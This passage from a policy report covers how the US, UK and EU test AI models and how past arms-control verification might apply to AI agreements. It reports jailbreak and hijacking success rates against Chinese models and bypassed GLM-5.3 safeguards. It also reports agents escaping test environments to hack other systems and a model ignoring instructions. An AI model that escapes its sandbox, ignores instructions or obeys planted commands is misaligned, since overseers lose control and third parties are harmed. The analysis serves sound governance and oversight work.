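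CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

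DeepSeek appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks it chose itself. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests used non-public questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, they scored 96 and 90.

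The centre also tests how easily people can misuse or subvert a model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

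GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused in ten tasks where it was asked, with no stated purpose, to build an exploit, which is a program that uses a software flaw to attack.

Lutnick saw the 2025 results as evidence of an American lead. "American AI dominates," he said, and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The British institute measures much the same gap, but treats it as roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download the same abilities. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. According to The Decoder, the institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, and warned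 of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The United States publishes tests of Chinese models partly because it is much easier to test them and publish the results, not only because they are Chinese. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, release their weights, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without permission. American companies mostly keep their weights private and share models with the government under agreements that protect their secrets.

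Open weights also make it hard to keep foreign testers out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, conducted before Moonshot had released the model's weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, although the network had no active defenders. Washington was evidently comfortable with a foreign ally testing a rival country's model.

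A month later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A company in the country that is behind thus accepted a short delay for safety, though the delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

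### Who sees the results

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026. He called it off hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a reduced version on 2 June.

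*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, orders a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework on schedule in August. Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House published neither the document nor the metrics.

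The administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a longer decline. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

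The formula predicts secrecy, but the most revealing objection to secrecy came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who shares the competitive outlook. He asked the White House to let the centre publish again. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praises the centre for showing in public "the relative capability of leading Chinese AI models compared to U.S. offerings". Within weeks the centre was publishing again, on GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3.

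So a government in a contest has a reason to publish evaluations that embarrass a rival and to keep quiet about its own models. But publishing a flaw can also help the rival's developers fix it. In 2025, Z.ai could read an American report on how badly DeepSeek's agents had resisted hijacking, and in 2026 its own model resisted well. There is no evidence that the report led to this result, but if it did, the report made Chinese AI safer and more competitive.

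Secret tests also leave outsiders unable to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would make the assessments somewhat more independent without revealing anything to China, so even a government with a high *w* ought to accept it.

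### What must follow from a bad result

The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance. Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This in effect shut down both models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had no choice but to cut off everyone.

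The administration was therefore willing to stop an American company from distributing a model, at least when it could define the danger as foreigners getting hold of it. This fits poorly with the idea that competition rules out blocking, and better with the formula, since keeping a strong model from a rival makes *g* negative. But a company that has seen this happen may be less willing to volunteer its next model for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects compliance, and notes that the voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

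The European Union has gone furthest in attaching consequences to tests. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

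European governments may be strict about tests because they see AI mainly as a shared danger. But they also have less to lose from delaying a model, since most of the companies that would have to do so are American, and that alone could explain the strictness.

The Commission may soon use its powers. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, even the strictest of these regimes doesn't cover the testing in which the most serious accidents of 2026 occurred, because it regulates the products companies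 sell but not their laboratory work.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to much less. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Even so, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since signatories have to do so little, the cost of testing can hardly explain their absence. They may have objected to outside testing in principle, or thought the declaration not worth the trouble.

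On 16 October 2026, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block models, but this power would be very hard to use because the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The law that Amodei proposed in November would let the government block risky training.

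A test can establish that a model can build a working exploit or give useful advice about a pathogen, but it can't establish that catastrophe is "imminent." That depends on who gets the model and what they intend, which the test can't measure. Even if a model showed dangerous abilities on every test, the government could still lack a case that catastrophe was imminent.

### Does security testing cover loss of control?

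An optimistic reading is that by paying for "security", governments also build capacity for "safety" work they would never fund directly, because the two need much of the same equipment and many of the same people. CAISI can test American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which few outsiders can do. CAISI and its British counterpart also have simulated networks on which an agent can work for hours. A government that later becomes worried about loss of control would already have some of the staff and equipment it needs.

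The US government has already moved a little in that direction. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. Its ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government. Security agencies are thus describing loss of control in security terms. But the practices are voluntary, and they mostly cover how a company should handle an incident rather than how to identify beforehand which models are likely to cause one.

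On the pessimistic reading, testing for loss of control differs from testing for misuse because it has to show what a model does without being told to, rather than what it can do on request. The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on general abilities, cyber abilities, hijacking and safeguards, but none on whether the model oversteps its instructions of its own accord. The centre's other recent work also mostly concerns misuse. It includes a draft guide on measuring how much help a model gives its users and, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a benchmark for chemistry risks produced with the company Scale AI.

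Evaluators can test both whether a model can carry out cyber attacks and whether it follows instructions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private security firm, tested GLM-5.3 for both. Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyber attacks at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions.

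For some years the difference mattered little. A model that can't break into a network when ordered to won't do it on its own initiative either, so a low score on a hacking test also gave some reassurance about control. But in the Kimi K3 comparison, the best models took full control of the target in about half of the tasks. A test of ability can no longer rule out an escape by models like these, so evaluators need to know how the models behave when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

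The optimists are probably right about the people and the equipment, and Britain's institute shows that work on control can continue after a change of name. The American case is weaker because the June order confines its classified benchmark to cyber capabilities. A developer could volunteer a model, give the NSA its full 30 days and still not learn whether the model follows instructions.

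## Verification: what inspection reveals, in past arms control and for AI

A government can test its own models and keep the results to itself. But once it promises a rival that it will hold back, the rival will want to check, and an inspector who can detect cheating will also learn other things. Governments faced this problem with battleships, nuclear weapons and biological weapons long before AI.

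### Why states turn inspectors away

Two states that would end an arms race in about the same relative position could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to race, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to open their territory to inspection because inspection good enough to catch cheating may also show a rival how to attack. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by allowing inspection.

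In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave the arming state better off by *G* than if the other caught and punished it. Keeping the agreement saves the two sides *S* between them, which the watching state can pass on as a reward and withdraw if the other cheats. Suppose that monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability *d*. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as

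[λ + *d*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The state loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if monitors detect the attempt before it is finished. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 0.5 for *k* and 10 percent for λ, monitors must catch at least 50 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, they must catch 82 percent. If the chance stays at 10 percent but success is worth only 30, they need to catch only 17 percent. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb matters much less to a state that faces a hundred declared ones.

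Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough cheating that an agreement needs no inspectors. Otherwise, the monitored state has to open up enough for inspectors to detect cheating. But if it opens up too much, the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or arm more effectively than by keeping the agreement. If monitors must catch 50 percent of attempts to cheat, but the most openness the monitored state can safely allow would let them catch only 40 percent, no agreement is possible, although both states would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this upper limit on openness, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

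Iraq is their starkest case. It had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept resisting the most intrusive inspections. To be sure Iraq was hiding nothing, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had concealed the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

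This calls for a correction to the relative-gains formula. There, a state minded what its rival learned (*g*) only to the extent that it cared about its relative position (*w*). But information can also help a rival do direct damage. If that damage is *h*, a state adopts a measure alone when

*p* + (1 − *w*)*b* − *c* − *wg* − *h* > 0

A state with a *w* of 0 minds *h* as much as any other state. A government may therefore turn inspectors away out of fear, even if it isn't hiding a violation and doesn't see the matter as a contest for the lead. The relative-capability framing can still add to that fear, because a government that expects a conflict will expect more damage from whatever its rival finds out.

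### Technologies whose uses look alike

How much an inspector has to see depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and economies use them. Monitors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, but if the technology is widely used, a closer inspection also reveals more about the state's other military and economic activities.

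| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited visits. Example: warships |
| **They look alike** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable. Example: nuclear fuel plants | The "dead zone", where the necessary inspection reveals too much. Examples: drones, cyber weapons |

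Satellites moved from one corner of this table to the opposite one. In 1966 American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult for the Soviet Union to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States called the shuttle civilian but had trouble finding a way to prove it. Armies and companies had also come to depend on satellites, so the Reagan administration warned that inspections could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks on a ban failed between 1978 and 1989.

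### Six attempts to limit arms

The rivals went on competing after all six of the attempts in this table.

| Proposal or treaty | What it covered | How others could check | How the competition went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | Spies and press reports | Navies built more cruisers |
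| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | All atomic weapons | An international authority with its own inspectors | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments outside the tester's territory | The superpowers carried out over 1,000 tests underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
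| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, and defences against missiles | Satellites | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site for 13 years | Both sides kept long-range missiles and missiles launched from ships and aircraft |

Three of these agreements worked largely because outsiders could see what mattered. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long "from one source or another". The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but those would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspection partly because it was embarrassed by how low its military stores were, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If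 France had found out, it might have stopped believing British promises of help.

The Washington treaty also set relative capability directly, fixing tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan had asked for 7 tons to every 10 American tons, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would settle for 6. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases. Japan's chief delegate reasoned that his country would fall further behind in an unlimited race with American industry, while the American government doubted that Congress would pay for one. Each therefore expected to do better with the treaty than without it. By contrast, the two states that refuse a joint pause in AI do so because each expects to lose by it. Rivals that count relative gains can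 thus agree on a limit if they can agree on a ranking. But Japan later stopped accepting third place, demanded equality, and gave notice at the end of 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

The test ban talks were difficult because distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three. That summer the two sides stopped trying to agree on inspections and banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty removed most of the fallout, which had endangered everyone, while letting both sides continue developing weapons.

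The inspections may not have been the real obstacle, however. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, so they might well have opposed a full ban even if Khrushchev had agreed to seven visits. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site to measure underground explosions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats this as a precedent for rivals developing verification methods together. A 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

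SALT I relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The United States had proposed a similar freeze in 1964, but it failed over inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit it to missiles being moved into silos, which distinguished them from space rockets. Some evidence supports Vaynman and Volpe, since American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not tell them apart from the missile programme. Both changes probably helped.

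Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement limited what satellites could count. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could accept the smaller number partly because it led in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. President Nixon's administration negotiated even though it saw itself in a contest with the Soviet Union. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage all at once when it negotiated the treaty on missile defences, signed the same day.

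The Baruch Plan is a poor test of either theory, because it failed for too many reasons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous atomic facility, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the existing ones destroyed first. Under the plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had the weapons and the knowledge. Ten countries voted for the plan in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

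States accepted nuclear inspections in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe explain this by the isolation of nuclear plants, where inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections would let it show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. This explains why states could tolerate inspection, but not why the effort succeeded in 1968 after failing in 1946 with the same technology. Much of the reason must be that the treaty let the five countries that already had bombs keep them, so the most powerful states asked others to accept inspections and gave away little themselves.

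The INF negotiations are the best evidence that careful design can limit what inspection reveals. Some of the missiles were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, where Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round it asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the factory gate would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles.

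A change of leadership also helped. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that domestic political upheaval of this kind can make arms control possible. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights have also broken down, and in 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, which limits long-range weapons.

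The Biological Weapons Convention falls in the dead zone, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. States signed it anyway, without inspections. The United States had already ended its programme in 1969, thinking that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, so it sacrificed little by signing. The Soviet Union signed and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

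Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of their theory because it could not be enforced. That is generous, because the theory predicts that states will fail to reach agreements on such technologies, and they reached this one. The case shows that rivals may well sign a ban they can't check, particularly if they don't much want the weapon, and that each then learns very little from the other's signature. When other countries tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspections might expose trade secrets and its biodefence work.

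Detecting cheating also achieves little if nobody acts on it. American officials suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk by 1980, but the Soviet programme continued for another decade. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington habitually overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state caught cheating always loses its reward, but better inspection deters nobody if the watching state prefers to ignore violations.

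### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An inspector would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it was military, and AI will be part of so many other things that few states would allow such an inspection. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they build, because other states can observe the effects of its use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical and biological weapons by banning their use in war. But other states can then respond only after the damage is done, so limits on use are a poor safeguard against a model that escapes its makers' control.

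Their prediction goes beyond their evidence, because they tested the theory on 24 technologies that are weapons or carry weapons and excluded those that only improve other equipment, as much of AI does. Their argument also concerns military uses of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI and would not be integrated into the economy, which would make it the easiest case in the table.

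The companies closest to superintelligence, if any are close, currently train their models in the same data centres that serve their customers, not at a secret government site in the desert. These buildings are easy to see from above, but it is much harder to determine what happens inside them. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to determine this without exposing the models.

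### Six ways of checking, and what each would reveal

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account. They consider rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a frontier model or running it for millions of users. Companies would declare this work in confidence. A verifier would then need to establish four things:

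- The declared work really took place as described.
- The work obeyed the rules, for example because the model passed the agreed tests.
- The declared data centres did nothing else of importance.
- There were no undeclared data centres.

A cheat will look for the easiest of these four points to get around, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four.

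| Layer | What it would detect | What it might disclose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration, from records that the chip itself signs | Only a verdict if it works; models and code if someone breaks it | Early versions exist but are probably breakable |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Samples of that data, unless the analysis stays in a sealed system | Needs new devices and unsolved analysis |
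| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Little from the readings, more from the checks that go with them | Needs new sensors, unsolved analysis and secure computers |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | Whatever the informant tells | Could start soon; depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
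| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, including hidden sites | Whatever spies happen to find | In use already; effectiveness unclear |

Suppose a company declares one training run for a data centre. To test whether the run took place, the verifier repeats random segments of it on other computers and checks whether the results match. Power meters then show how much electricity the chips used. If the declared run explains only 70 percent of it, the company has to account for the rest. The company might evade the first check by forging a record that passes a partial repeat, or the second by claiming that the declared run was less efficient than it was, which would hide electricity used for other work.

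Repeating part of a training run means handling the model and its data, the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the company being checked controls the building's communications and lets out only a few bits of information, such as "pass" or "fail". This is much the same idea as the sensor at the gate of the Soviet missile factory. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chips designed to run one party's test on another party's model without either party seeing what the other supplied.

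Chips of that kind have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had passed a demanding certification. In 2024 Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and its competitor AMD's products for protecting data this way. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware after selling it, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Separate devices can be simpler and so easier to secure, but each side would have to scan some and take others apart to check that the other side had not built in a means of spying or sabotage.

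*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing that problem by monitoring only the link between a data centre and the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. The method collects evidence of what a known cluster has done, but it can't find undeclared clusters.

A government that wants to stay ahead has its own reason to pay for this research. The United States now controls exports of advanced chips country by country because it can't see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues point out that if it could see this, American companies might sell more chips abroad without supporting the uses Washington fears. In the formula, devices that reveal how chips are used would have a private benefit *p* even if no treaty followed.

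### Finding hidden data centres

Undeclared data centres are the hardest part of verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones. The paper measures a data centre's size by the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power. A data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually detect it. At 1,000, its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, it fits in a 12-metre container.

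In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was a single study by an outsider, and intelligence agencies may do better, but none of the data centres was being deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state trying to hide sites could conceal ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

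Whether such a site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two most permissive. The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach these limits, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

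| Size of hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

At the highest limit, only the largest hidden site is a serious threat, but a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed the lowest limit within a month. The limit also has to fall over time, because better algorithms need fewer calculations to produce a model of the same ability. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a limit of 10²⁷ calculations would have to drop to 10²⁶ to cover the same models. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could then reach the limit in about ten months instead of eight years.

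Sales records help close the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, although the data centres it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. New chips would be much easier to track because few companies can produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and only three companies supply the fast memory they use. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

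Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that verification needn't be perfect as long as cheating is likely enough to be detected and the consequences of detection are serious enough. This agrees with Coe and Vaynman's model, and with the trust dilemma, in which modest confidence in the other side can be enough. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. But satellites couldn't detect most of these signs, because they would appear inside laboratories.

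The same is true of research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to verify limits on research rather than chips, and warns that such work could also guide evaders. A new algorithm can exist in one person's head, so finding it would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

### Putting inspectors in the laboratory

States prepared to give up secrecy have a much simpler option. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through the data centres, question employees and read code, messages and records of computer use, but not change anything. Companies already log most of this, so the scheme needs no new technology. Inspectors could check even detailed rules,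 such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research without supervision.

The article accepts that inspection would leak trade secrets, but argues that they already leak. Employees change jobs, companies share discoveries widely among their staff, and a determined state can bribe an insider or break into a network. If that is right, inspection would give a rival little that it couldn't get anyway, and *g* would be small.

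The argument is less convincing about *h*, the damage a rival could do with what it learns. The article suggests that if a country refused inspection, its rival could slow it down by sabotaging its training runs. An inspector who had spent a year in a data centre would know how to do that. American AI companies also supply the armed forces, so a Chinese inspector might learn something about American military planning. Whole-lab inspection resembles the "anytime, anywhere" proposal that the United States withdrew in the 1980s when it considered having Soviet inspectors on its own territory. The article cites later inspections, in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases, but those covered only certain weapons under narrow rules and did not give inspectors access to the other side's confidential communications.

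A government might still accept the risk after a bad enough accident, when *b* would look much larger. The proposal is useful mainly because it separates the objection that states can't verify an agreement from the objection that they won't, because doing so would expose their secrets. People often confuse the two. If the United States and China could send inspectors tomorrow, the lack of a secure chip supports only the second objection.

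### Where the nuclear analogy fails

People who design AI agreements often start with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches the agency's practices to equivalents for AI. A register of chips would correspond to the agency's accounts of nuclear material, power readings to its environmental samples, and controls on chip factories to restrictions on enrichment. The paper also notes that border guards can detect smuggled nuclear material by its radiation, but chips emit no radiation.

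The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium a country would need for a first bomb. The equivalent quantity for AI shrinks every year, so an AI agreement would have to revise its threshold constantly, and a state that expected to lose by a revision could block it.

Destroying an AI model is also less final than destroying a missile. Inspectors who watched a Soviet missile burn knew that there was one fewer missile. The weights of a frontier model fit on a few hard drives, so a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy somewhere else. An agreement can more easily limit the chips that run a model than the model itself.

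The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the plants it visits have little to do with their armed forces. An agreement on frontier AI would have to give inspectors access to companies in the two strongest competing states, whose armies, banks and hospitals use those companies' models. The INF Treaty is therefore the closer precedent, because the two superpowers inspected each other. But its inspectors checked a few types of missile at listed sites, and both governments were willing to give up the whole class of missiles.

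AI should be easier to verify than nuclear weapons in two respects. Advanced chips depend on a handful of suppliers, whereas many countries mine uranium. A computer can also test a model and report only whether it passed. This is harder to arrange for a warhead because its radiation can reveal its design. If the sealed systems that Baker and colleagues describe worked, inspectors could catch cheating while learning almost nothing else, which would largely remove the obstacle Coe and Vaynman identify. Many of the devices this would require have not yet been built or stress-tested.

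## Measures rivals accept while they go on competing

In 2026 the United States and China reached several understandings about AI that require neither inspectors nor secure chips. None of them limits what either country may build or obliges anyone to hold back a model. Because the two governments were openly competing at the time, these understandings are useful evidence of which measures rivals will accept.

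Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Trade took up much of the agenda each time. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Washington, September 2026

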